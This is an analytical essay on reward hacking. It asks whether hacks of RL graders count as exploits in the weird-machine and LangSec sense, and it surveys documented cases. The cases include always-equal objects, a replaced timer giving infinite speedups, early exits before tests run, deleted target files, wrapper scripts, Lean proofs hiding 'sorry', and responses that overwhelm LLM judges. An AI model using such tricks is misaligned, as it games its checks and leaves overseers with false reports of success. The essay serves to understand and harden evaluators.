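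In this attack, the saved object puts the grader into the weird state, and the comparison code is the program. The attack needs almost no setup because the grader is always waiting for a response. The data starts running as a program when the grader tests for equality. In this second variant the response supplies both the value and the comparison, whereas in the first the language supplies the comparison. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code even earlier, while an object is being rebuilt, and checking the object's type just before the comparison would then be too late. This kind of takeover has happened in practice. In an earlier version of a task in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent ran code on the machine that graded it.

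*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar pair, a source program and its compiled version. In the source program, a database query takes an integer that identifies a user. In the compiled version it takes a string, which makes SQL injection possible. The paper defines an exploit as an attack that produces behavior in the compiled program that nothing interacting with the source program could produce.

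Their work also shows why it matters how a grader handles bad input. They consider a program that should only print non-negative numbers, and add a check that skips printing when the number is negative. The check leaves a small weird machine, because the program can now print nothing, which the source program never does. Printing 0 for negative numbers removes the weird machine. A grader that crashes on malformed answers has the same flaw if the training code discards those responses, because a response that should have scored 0 gets no score.

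A weird state does not always lead to an exploit. For example, a response to the second variant could contain the fraction 102/2 with a comparison method that works correctly. The intended machine has no state for a fraction, but the security property holds because the grader outputs 1 for a correct answer.

A grader can also violate the property without entering a weird state. Suppose a mistake in the first variant makes it compare only the first digit, so that "59" earns reward. Holding 59 and having output 1 are both sane states, and the error lies in the step between them. Paykin and colleagues criticise Dullien's account because it doesn't count an unintended move between two sane states as an exploit. One could redraw the intended machine so that its state still includes the answer when it outputs the score. "Answered 59, scored 1" would then match no intended state and would be weird.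 Even so, nothing in "59" would act as an instruction once the grader was in that state, so calling it a program for a weird machine would add nothing to the explanation that the grader accepted a wrong answer.

### When success never reaches the grader

Dullien's security properties concern a machine's own states, inputs and outputs. For the toy grader, "no reward without a correct response" is such a property, because the grader's memory holds both the response and the reference answer. In principle, it is also such a property for coding tasks. There are finitely many responses up to a given length, and if the task is stated precisely, each is either correct or not. So there exists a finite state machine, in the form of a huge lookup table, that rewards exactly the correct ones. No general procedure could fill in the table, since the correctness of programs is undecidable, but the property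 is still well defined.

It loses that meaning when success depends on something that never reaches the grader. Suppose an agent has to arrange a refund for a customer, and the grader reads the agent's final message and activity log. One agent arranges the refund. Another doesn't, but produces the same message and log. The grader receives the same input in both cases, so even the intended machine, which has no bugs, cannot reward one agent and refuse the other. A security property has to hold for the intended machine, so "no reward without a refund" is not a security property of any grader that ever rewards that message and log.

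*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with rewards. It defines reward hacking as a mismatch between the proxy reward used in training and the true reward, which it describes as "often unavailable". In one of its cases, the proxy checks only the final answer, while the true reward also requires sound reasoning. Dullien's definition requires the true reward to be specified as a machine, so it is hard to apply when the true reward is unavailable.

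One remedy is to widen the boundary of the machine. If it includes the payment system, the refund becomes one of its states, and the property can be stated again. This suits coding agents, because their sandbox often contains most of what determines success. But a larger machine has more states that can go wrong, and the agent may be able to write to some of them. Widening the boundary also doesn't help with facts that no system records, such as whether the customer understood the agent's explanation.

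The designer could instead choose a weaker property, such as "no reward unless the log shows a refund". An agent can satisfy this property by writing a false refund entry in a log it is allowed to edit. By Dullien's definition this is not an exploit, even though the customer has no refund.

### Problems present by design

In the abstract for a 2018 talk on the paper, Dullien (2018) says the approach focuses on memory corruption but can be applied to many vulnerabilities caused by other programming mistakes. It does not address side channels (leaks through effects such as timing), protocol weaknesses, or security problems "present by design".

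The toy grader's second variant fits this scope if its author made a mistake. The models that passed tests for a graphics kernel by calling ready-made PyTorch modules are harder to include, because theirs was a specification gap, where the evaluator runs as designed but the design rewards the wrong thing.

The hack of a specification gap is not an exploit in Dullien's sense, whichever machine counts as the intended one. If the intended machine is the one the designer specified, it rewards any code that passes the tests. "No reward without a kernel" is false of that machine, so it isn't a security property, and the models violated none. If the intended machine is an ideal grader that rewards only real kernels, the tests emulate it badly and the models did violate a security property. But the test program never entered a weird state that the models could program.

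Paykin and colleagues' definition has a similar limitation, which they acknowledge. A program that stores its users' passwords in plain text is insecure by most people's standards, but the compiled version does exactly what the source code specifies, so their framework classes it as unexploitable.

The line between a bug and a design decision is also unclear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the agent uses a glitch or omission in the environment. A designer would fix the first kind by changing what is rewarded and the second by repairing the environment. But the paper calls the boundary fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

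*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that advanced security exploits mostly reuse the target's own mechanisms as designed. It treats the programmer's initial error as one of many ways to reach the same weird machine, so fixing that error leaves the others available. The exploit of the second toy grader is an example, since Python's designers meant objects to define their own comparisons.

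Whether that grader has a bug therefore depends on what its author meant to accept. If the specification requires a number, an object with its own comparison code exploits a programming mistake. If the specification allows any object that Python reports as equal to 51, the same response meets it, and the fault is in the design.

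## Documented reward hacks tested against the definition

The toy grader is invented, and real reward hacks may not resemble its exploit. Three questions help to tell whether a given hack does. Did the evaluator enter a state that its designer never intended? Did the policy's output then steer what the evaluator did next? Or did the evaluator run as written and reward the wrong thing? The second question is harder to answer for graders that run code, because they execute the policy's program on purpose. For these graders, the test is whether the program changed the part of the computation that decides the verdict.

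### Hacks that took control of the check

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as an evolutionary search. Several language models propose kernels, an evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed, and the best correct kernels go into the prompts for later proposals. The paper reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and speedups of 50 times or more on a few operations. The search selected kernels using the evaluator's results, without changing any model's weights.

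Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. Sakana then admitted in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (reproduced in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). If that is accurate, the answer to the first two questions is yes, because memory held something the designers had not intended and the evaluation then skipped a step it should have carried out. The quoted statement gives no further detail about the mechanism, so this verdict rests on Sakana's own description.

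In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which describes a better-understood case. One hack in the paper uses an object that compares as equal to anything, much like the saved object that defeated the toy grader. A coding test that compares such an object with an expected value runs the policy's comparison code, as the toy grader did, so this hack is also an exploit.

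A hack of KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used, matches Dullien's account even more closely. The KernelBench grader times a kernel by reading Python's clock before and after running it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) explains that the candidate's code can replace the clock function with one that always returns zero. The grader's unchanged timing code then calculates that the kernel took no time and reports an infinite speedup. It applies steps written for a working clock to a state in which the clock is stuck, and the fake clock's values determine the result.

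The reported speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, so a hack can also inflate it by slowing the reference. In the same work, the researchers told an agent to cheat and let it read the grader's source. The agent found the reference model in memory and made it do useless work before each timed run. The agent's kernel then appeared 93,862 times faster than the reference.

### A crash and an overflow

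Older examples come from programs that improve by mutation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in that field. In one, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a square an enormous distance away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

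This does not fit Dullien's definition of an exploit, although it looks like an attack and a security researcher would probably call it denial of service. The opponents left their intended states but then stopped, so no later input could steer them. The tournament itself worked as intended, since a player who crashed lost. It rewarded the wrong thing because its rules gave a win for crashing an opponent, without requiring the winner to line up five pieces.

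Another account from 1997 involves a real bug in the evaluator. Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and scored it in a simulation that rewarded low mechanical stress. Some of the evolved software braked so hard that the number for the force overflowed its allotted memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress and gave a perfect score. The intended physics has no state that combines huge pressure with zero force, so the answer to the first question is yes. But the software did not use that state to direct anything, and the simulator simply finished its calculation. The bug rewarded a wrong answer, as did the toy grader that compared only the first digit.

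Lehman and colleagues classify both cases as exploitation of bugs, which they separate from misspecified fitness functions (the scores that evolution selects on). That division is sensible for someone repairing a simulator, but it doesn't separate exploits from other hacks, because neither the crash nor the overflow gave the evolved program a machine it could program.

### Checks that worked and rewarded the wrong thing

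Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier runs the submitted rule and checks that it puts every listed train in the right group. Some submissions listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. Others disguised the list as a rule that sent a train east if it had one of several cars, each identified by name.

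The list is a valid logic program, the interpreter ran it correctly, and every label was right, so this verifier never entered an unintended state. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rechecked each submission on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of names fails.

GPT-5 nano submitted a list that passed the usual check on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, including 184 of the 250 hardest. The much stronger GPT-5 did so on four puzzles, and the older GPT-4 models and the Ministral models never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training with verifiable rewards, but their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that were trained this way produced no lists.

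Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming verifier. In the run with the usual verifier, reward from that verifier and reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, reward from the usual verifier kept rising while reward under renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The remedy was a different standard of correctness, and protecting the original verifier's memory, however thoroughly, would not have had the same effect.

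Code fitted to visible tests is a similar case. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. The crudest such code is a lookup table of the tests' inputs and expected outputs. The test runner compares the code's real outputs with the real expected values and correctly reports that they match.

Sometimes the tests leave a model little alternative to hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, contains at least nine ambiguous problems. For some of these, the tests accept only one arbitrary choice among the answers the problem statement allows. In others, the tests contradict the statement, for example by requiring a 0 where it specifies positive integers. Models hacked these problems much more often than the rest. Moya and colleagues assume that a verifier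 accepts every correct response, so their analysis leaves out cases like these, where an honest solution fails and a hack passes.

KernelBench had similar gaps. It tests kernels on random inputs, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that the outputs of some of its functions barely depend on those inputs. One task takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n fractions that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n. Another subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with 0, so if the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0. A kernel that returns a constant would pass both tests and run very quickly.

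Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) followed up on the Sakana episode in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Most of the flaws they describe are in the tasks themselves, such as slow baselines and outputs that vary too little.

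A hack can pass even a flawless test of the submitted code. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, with no such jump on other benchmarks. The hacks it lists include searching the web for reference solutions. A copied repair may be correct, in which case it is not an accepted error. The grader rewards it because it receives no information about where the code came from, just as the customer-service agent's grader received no information about the real refund.

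If the evaluator is a neural network, there is no clear way to tell whether it reached a weird state, because nobody has a list of the internal activations that represent stages of proper grading. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the training reward with a score from GPT-4o, used as a stand-in for the truth. In a run whose verifier was a fine-tuned language model, the GPT-4o score dropped steeply towards the end of training. Runs with a rule-based verifier or an untuned model showed no such instability. The fine-tuned verifier computed what its weights specified, so a specification gap is the best available description of the failure.

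### Interfering with the check

Other hacks change whether or how the check runs. Helff and colleagues, summarising earlier work, mention models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions, or ended the program early to get a passing score. The early exit works against graders like the twenty-line pytest program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which records a pass if the policy's code ends the shared process with exit code zero before the tests run.

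That grader is in a sane state throughout. It is designed to read an exit code, and it receives a normal one. Once the tests stopped, their code did nothing further that the policy could direct. Editing a test file is similar, since the runner loads the file and runs the weaker tests correctly. Neither case involves a weird machine. The policy used powers the designer had already given it, such as ending a process or writing to a folder.

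Even so, these hacks are not specification gaps. The designer intended to reward code only if the original tests ran and passed. The early exit violates this security property of the intended grader, whereas the list of train labels violates no property that the usual verifier was designed to have.

Repeating the same check where the policy's code cannot alter it separates hacks that tamper with the check from hacks that pass it as written. Code that passed by exiting early would fail the original tests if they were run from outside. The replaced clock and the always-equal object would also lose their effect if the grader kept the time in a separate process and received results as plain numbers. The labels and the lookup table would still pass. Isolating the check stops both exploits and interference, so a developer choosing a defence can treat them together, though only exploits run a weird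 machine in Dullien's sense.

Lehman and colleagues describe an early case of interference. An evolutionary system for repairing programs scored each candidate by comparing its output with a target file. One candidate deleted the target files, and the scoring code, with nothing to compare, gave every candidate a perfect score, which corrupted selection for the whole generation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* identifies a possible cheat in KernelBench that also depends on contact between the policy's code and the check. KernelBench runs the reference first, so a kernel could pick up the reference's results from memory. This would not work if the reference ran elsewhere.

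The same task can be hacked through interference or through a gap in the check. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display so that xrandr, a standard display tool, would report three resolutions. One agent interfered by replacing xrandr with a script that printed the three resolutions, which a trusted copy of xrandr would expose. Another built empty packages with the names of the required software, and the package manager reported them as installed. A trusted copy of the package manager would give the same answer, because packages with those names were present. This hack exploited a gap, since the check looked only at names.

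One could object that the machine's boundary includes the whole sandbox, which would make an edited test file an unintended state and the test runner, working from it, a weird machine. This reading makes sense if the designer declared the tests off limits. Without such a declaration, nearly any contents of the sandbox are an intended state, because an agent's job is to change files.

| Case | Unintended state? | Did the response steer the check from there? | Ran as written, rewarding the wrong thing? | Verdict |
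|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's memory exploit | Yes, by Sakana's account | Yes | No | Exploit |
| Always-equal object | Yes | Yes | No | Exploit |
| Replaced clock | Yes | Yes | No | Exploit |
| Early exit | No | No, it stopped the tests | No, the tests never ran | Interference |
| Deleted target files | No | No | Yes, but without its files | Interference |
| Far-away move | Only in the opponents | No, they crashed | Yes | Specification gap |
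| Code fitted to visible tests | No | No | Yes | Specification gap |
| Labels in place of a rule | No | No | Yes | Specification gap |

An ordinary bug is enough to explain the aircraft simulator's overflow, which fits none of the three verdicts. It is not interference, because it would repeat on an isolated machine, and it is not a specification gap, because the code did not do what its author meant.

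### Mismorphism

In each of these cases, someone believed something false about the evaluator. *Mismorphism*, a 2019 LangSec paper by Anantharaman, Kothari and colleagues, bases a definition on such beliefs. A mismorphism is a mapping between two representations of reality that fails to preserve a property it should. The representations might be a designer's mental model of a program and the program itself.

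Anantharaman and colleagues define a mismorphism by how several parties judge a statement about the system. The parties can include the designer, the implementor, the user and an "oracle" whose judgement is correct by definition, and each judges the statement true, false or uncertain. There is a mismorphism if one party judges it true and another false, or if any party is uncertain. Their examples include Heartbleed, an encryption software vulnerability caused by a missing comparison of two length fields. The people who built the software believed the statement "the program performs the length check", which was false.

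The paper sorts eleven known vulnerabilities by five kinds of mistaken belief. People wrongly believed that

- an input language was decidable
- input stayed the same, or had passed full validation, by the time the program used it
- two parsers were equivalent
- the program performed a necessary check
- a value kept one type throughout.

Several reward hacks fit this list. The always-equal object violates the assumption that a result has a fixed type. Edited tests violate the assumption that data stays the same over time, here between when the designer wrote the tests and when they ran.

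The definition also covers specification gaps. One example is the statement "any submission that labels every train correctly contains a rule". If the designer believed it, the designer and the oracle disagree. If the designer never thought about lists of names, the designer's judgement is arguably uncertain, which also counts as a mismorphism. Anantharaman and colleagues treat a vulnerability as evidence of a weird machine, and a weird machine as evidence of a mismorphism. But a mismorphism can exist without a weird machine, as it does when a verifier rewards a list of labels.

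However, none of the five kinds describes such a gap, because all of them concern how a program handles its input. Describing it would require a sixth kind, the belief that whatever passes the check has done the task. The paper allows for this by noting that practical constraints can make a specification differ from what the designer had in mind.

Mismorphism is too broad to define reward hacking because it also covers graders that reject correct answers. It is also too narrow, because designers often know about the gaps in their graders. A designer who writes twenty tests knows that they leave some inputs uncovered, so the designer and the oracle agree about that, yet a policy can still fit its code to the tests. One could call this a mismorphism by picking another statement that the designer got wrong, such as "the policy will not take advantage of this", but if the statement can be picked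 after the event, every surprise counts as a mismorphism.

Mismorphism is more useful for identifying whose belief needs correcting. The implementor in the replaced-clock case wrongly assumed that candidate code could not touch the timer. The designer made the mistake in the train-labels case, so even a flawless implementation would have reproduced it. Mismorphism explains little about how a hack proceeds, whereas Dullien's account describes what an attacker must do and in what order.

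### How much of reward hacking is exploitation

A count of reward hacks by mechanism would show directly what share are strict exploits. The partial evidence available suggests they are a minority. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way evolution surprises them. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 on KernelBench shows how much of an apparent gain can depend on faulty tasks.

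Both pieces of evidence may understate what agents do when they have a shell and can write to their sandbox. Zhong and colleagues collected hacks and found recurring patterns such as replacing system programs with wrapper scripts and reading answers from unguarded files. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion, and that subversion is a particularly acute problem for agents. The mix of hacks therefore depends on the evaluator. A grader that reads one integer gives an agent almost nothing to take over, while one that runs the policy's code in its own process is open to all three kinds of hack.

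How an exploit works makes no direct difference to the training signal. Moya and colleagues show that the training objective depends only on the total probability of acceptance, so an infinite speedup from a fake clock and a pass from a lookup table count the same if both earn full reward. Comparing exploits by mechanism is therefore more useful for choosing defences than for describing what training reinforces.

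Strictly applied, the comparison covers hacks in which the policy's output takes over part of the check. Most documented examples of these occur where the policy's code and the check share a process. Computer security more broadly also covers interference, since keeping untrusted code away from the tests is an old security problem. Neither covers specification gaps, because a bug-free verifier on a machine the policy cannot reach would still reward a list of train names if its designer asked only for correct labels.

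## The input languages evaluators accept, from numbers to programs to prose

How much control a policy can gain over a grader depends on the inputs the grader accepts. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a program is hard to secure when its valid inputs are hard to recognize. Evaluators are a good test of this claim because their inputs range from a single number to a page of prose.

According to the same report, a good parser is sound (it accepts only strings in its language), complete (it accepts every string in its language), and terminating (it always stops). A grader needs the same properties with respect to correct answers. An unsound grader rewards some wrong answers, an incomplete one rejects some correct answers, and one that doesn't terminate holds up training. The table lists five kinds of input, roughly from the easiest to judge to the hardest.

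| Input | Recognizer needed | What the input can make the evaluator compute | What a designer can decide in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Finite state machine | A choice among fixed values | The verdict on every possible input |
| Tool call | Parser with a stack, plus checks on names and types | A data structure, and whatever the tool does with it | Whether a call is well formed and matches the expected one |
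| Formal proof | Kernel of a proof assistant | A proof search that may run general-purpose code | That an accepted proof establishes the formal statement |
| Program | Parser for the syntax, nothing for correctness | Anything, within limits on time and memory | Whether the file parses |
| Prose | None, so a model stands in | A neural network's usual arithmetic on new numbers | Nothing about meaning |

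### Numbers and tool calls

The toy grader that accepted an optional minus sign and up to nine digits needs only a finite state machine to recognize its input. It accepts 2,222,222,220 possible strings. At a million strings a second, a developer could run the grader on all of them in 37 minutes and confirm that it rewards only the eight that write 51 with zero to seven leading zeros. This test would catch a grader that compares only the first digit or accepts answers that are off by one. The policy can still guess the answer, but the developer has a complete list of what earns reward.

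Few maths tasks are this simple, because most have answers with fractions, roots or formulas that people can write in endless ways. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can always decide whether two formulas in a variable x are equal if the formulas may use sines, exponentials and absolute values. Graders therefore use simplification rules and numerical comparison, which can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

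Parsing a tool call requires a stack if its fields can nest to any depth. The grader can then check that the call is well formed, that each value has the right type, and that it equals the expected value. Text fields that another program will read as code cause trouble, because the JSON parser treats their contents as ordinary strings. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono describe an attack on applications that let a language model query a database. The attacker manipulates the model into writing a harmful query, and the tool runs the raw text without first restricting it to a small, safe part of SQL.

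A call is therefore as hard to judge as the field that accepts the most expressive language. If that field holds a query, a grader can compare it character by character with a reference query. This avoids running anything but rejects correct queries that are written differently. A grader that runs the query accepts those variants, but it is then grading a program.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematics written in a formal language. Its users write a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Lean's front end runs the tactics to build a complete proof object, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks that object against the rules of logic. Checking a proof is mechanical, however much search it took to find. The kernel can fail to confirm an unusually intricate valid proof, but the only effect is that the policy misses a reward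 it deserved.

This arrangement comes close to what LangSec recommends. Tactics are programs, so the policy's text can make the front end compute almost anything, but this does no logical harm as long as the kernel checks the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists several ways to lose that protection. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling and running a program, so the grader has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Known bugs in that larger body of code have produced proofs of False, from which any statement follows.

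A problem file can also contain a shortcut for the prover. Benchmark authors often end an unproved statement with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean then records the statement as a fact that later code can cite. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 uses of `sorry` or an added axiom, all in the ProverBench benchmark.

The kernel's guarantee also covers only the formal statement, not its translation from the original problem. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 equals 0, so a careless translation can change a problem without causing an error. The audit that Gupta and Joshi cite produced thousands of findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. A prover can benefit from a weak translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Harmonic's system Aristotle resolved one of Paul Erdős's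 problems by proving a formal version weaker than the one he intended. Bad translations can also keep a prover from earning reward. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with faulty statements, but solved three and two of them, respectively, after the researchers corrected the statements.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reports

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a prover with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. They reported that the largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, which come mainly from school competitions, and 49 of the 658 problems in the harder PutnamBench. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who relayed suggestions from Lean users that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and hid a `sorry`.

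The Lean community's investigation confirmed a narrower claim. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary posted on the community's chat forum, Rute (2025) traced the problem to the tactic `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a fact that would finish the proof and puts a `sorry` in its place. Lean normally warns about any `sorry`, but Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used for its evaluations, gave no warning if a proof combined `apply?` with a jump between two of Lean's type levels. In those cases, it also didn't record the theorem or send the proof to the kernel. A grader that accepted any proof that produced no errors or warnings would count the problem as solved.

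Rute counted at least three such proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. DeepSeek's models therefore did score through a flaw in Lean, as charged, though the flaw was in the front end and not the kernel. The effect on the headline results looks small. Rute expected the miniF2F score to drop by one solution, or 0.4 percentage points on 244 test problems. The two PutnamBench proofs came from a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, while the reported 49 came from the large one. *ProofGate* audited 635 released miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina-Prover, and found no `sorry` and no axioms beyond those needed to trust the compiler. The audit covered only miniF2F, so it doesn't resolve Glazer's doubts about PutnamBench.

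Rute wrote that the model had learned the trick and noted that the jump between type levels was common in the smaller model's proofs. If training used the same version of Lean and the same check, every such proof earned full reward.

In Dullien's terms, the front end left its intended states, since it finished with neither an error nor a theorem. But the rest of the proof did not control what the front end did next. The flaw is an ordinary bug that rewarded a wrong answer, like the overflow in the aircraft simulator.

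Lean users regard lean4checker as the gold standard for checking proofs because it runs recorded theorems through the kernel again. On its own it would have missed these proofs, because Lean had recorded no theorem for it to recheck. Listing the axioms the theorem depends on would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. A grader therefore has to confirm that the kernel accepted the specific theorem required, as well as check that nothing went wrong.

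*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another faulty proof from the 7-billion-parameter model. It also compiled and contained `apply?`, and it passed a scan of the source text for the word `sorry`. An axiom check then showed that the theorem depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof. The paper attributes the proof's acceptance to the same bug in Lean 4.9.0, but according to Rute, that bug leaves no theorem to inspect. Here Lean had recorded a theorem with an incomplete proof, so the more likely cause is the text scan, which cannot find a `sorry` that a tactic inserts while it runs.

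Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers use patched versions of Lean, check axioms and make the training reward as strict as possible. All three are feasible because the kernel already does the hard part, checking whether a proof is valid, and developers only have to make sure that every proof reaches it.

### Programs and Rice's theorem

A proof grader can rely on a kernel because the policy must supply a proof along with its claim. A coding task usually asks only for code, and the grader has to run it because the task is about what the code does. The input language is therefore a full programming language, and restricting it to follow LangSec's advice to accept the simplest possible language would change the task.

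No program can determine in every case whether submitted code is correct. This limit is an instance of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. For any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, no procedure that always stops can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No grading program can correctly judge every program submitted for a task such as sorting. Suppose one could. Take any program P and any input x, and write a submission that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to be correct. This submission sorts every list if P stops on x, and never returns anything if P runs forever. The grader's verdict would therefore show whether P stops on x, and no program can determine that in every case.

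A code grader that always stops must therefore give up soundness or completeness. Tests give up soundness, because wrong code can pass them. Requiring a formal proof of correctness gives up completeness, because the grader then rejects correct code that comes without one. Letting the grader run forever would not help, because no amount of running confirms that code sorts infinitely many lists. The designer could make correctness decidable in principle by limiting the task to lists of ten 32-bit numbers and setting a time limit, but there are about 2 × 10^96 such lists, too many to test.

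Scanning submissions for cheating, such as overwriting the test file, runs into the same obstacle. If the sorting step in the construction above were replaced with a command that overwrites the file, a perfect scanner would again solve the halting problem. Any real scanner that always gives a verdict must therefore miss some cheats or reject some honest programs. A sandbox denies the program permission to write to the file, so nobody has to predict whether it would try.

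LangSec's advice still applies to the program's output. To grade a sorting task, the grader needs only that output, and a finite state machine can check that it is formatted as a list of integers. If the submission runs in one process and the grader reads its output as plain text in another, the grader is judging numbers again, and a trick like the always-equal object no longer works.

Some tasks permit a weaker input language. For example, if the task is to write a regular expression that matches dates in a given format, using only the classical operations, the grader can decide whether the submission accepts exactly the same strings as a reference expression, because equivalence is decidable for regular expressions. According to Sassaman and colleagues, it remains decidable for language classes up to deterministic context-free grammars, which cover many programming-language constructs.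 For such tasks, the designer can build a grader that is sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate.

### Prose read by a model

An evaluator that reads prose has no grammar to enforce. Any string could be an answer, and a language model, called a judge, decides whether it is a good one. Anyone can compute the judge's verdict by running the model on the response, but the right verdict has no definition. A criterion such as "explains the side effects clearly" has no exact meaning, unlike "sorts every list", which is exactly defined even though no procedure can decide it for all programs.

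Unless the right verdict is defined, a judge has no intended machine, so the term "weird state" does not apply to it. A judge also runs the same arithmetic on every response, so a misleading response does not make it run code written for another purpose.

A closer comparison is the adversarial example, an input found by searching for a neural network's mistakes. A typical one is a photograph with tiny pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel the animal in it. Repairing a parser does not remove the error, because it comes from what the network learned. Judges are also open to something like an older attack, SQL injection, which puts commands into a form field. A judge receives its instructions and the policy's response as a single text, so the response can contain instructions of its own. A database can keep a query separate from the values in it, but a judge has no equally firm boundary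 between its instructions and the response.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes a judge that failed during training. In the Gaia2 benchmark, an agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and other apps. A verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference list. Identifiers, such as the ID of the email the agent replies to, must match exactly, while a judge model compares free text.

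When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only such action is the final message to the user. The agent filled its messages with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. In the printed example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge passed a message that consisted mostly of nested template conditions for counting events and contained no meaningful answer.

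The judge only read this code; nothing in the verifier executed it. The message looked like a program but affected the judge as text, so LangSec's account of input as instructions doesn't explain why it worked. In later experiments, a second judgement, which assessed the message's style in the same way for every task, stopped the exploit.

A judge can also reward ordinary prose that falls short of the task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. A judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. The researchers compared two judges. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76–82% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B,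 agreed on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured exploitation as the share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% and 19–28% respectively, with no upward trend. Because the panel is also made of models, these figures measure disagreement with better judges. The researchers trained each main configuration only once.

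The judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted how much they would differ during training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria, against 4.8% for the strong judge, and 19.8% of science criteria, against 5.5%. Over training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. The standards differ slightly, since the first count relies on a majority of the panel and the second on a unanimous panel, but the later gap is wide enough to suggest that training enlarged the difference between the judges.

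Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. These errors did not require odd strings, and they resemble a lenient examiner's mistakes more than those of an image classifier fooled by altered pixels.

Developers cannot settle any of this before training, so they must watch for it while training runs. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end, even after the panel's score had levelled off or begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They show the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the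 panel score's peak.

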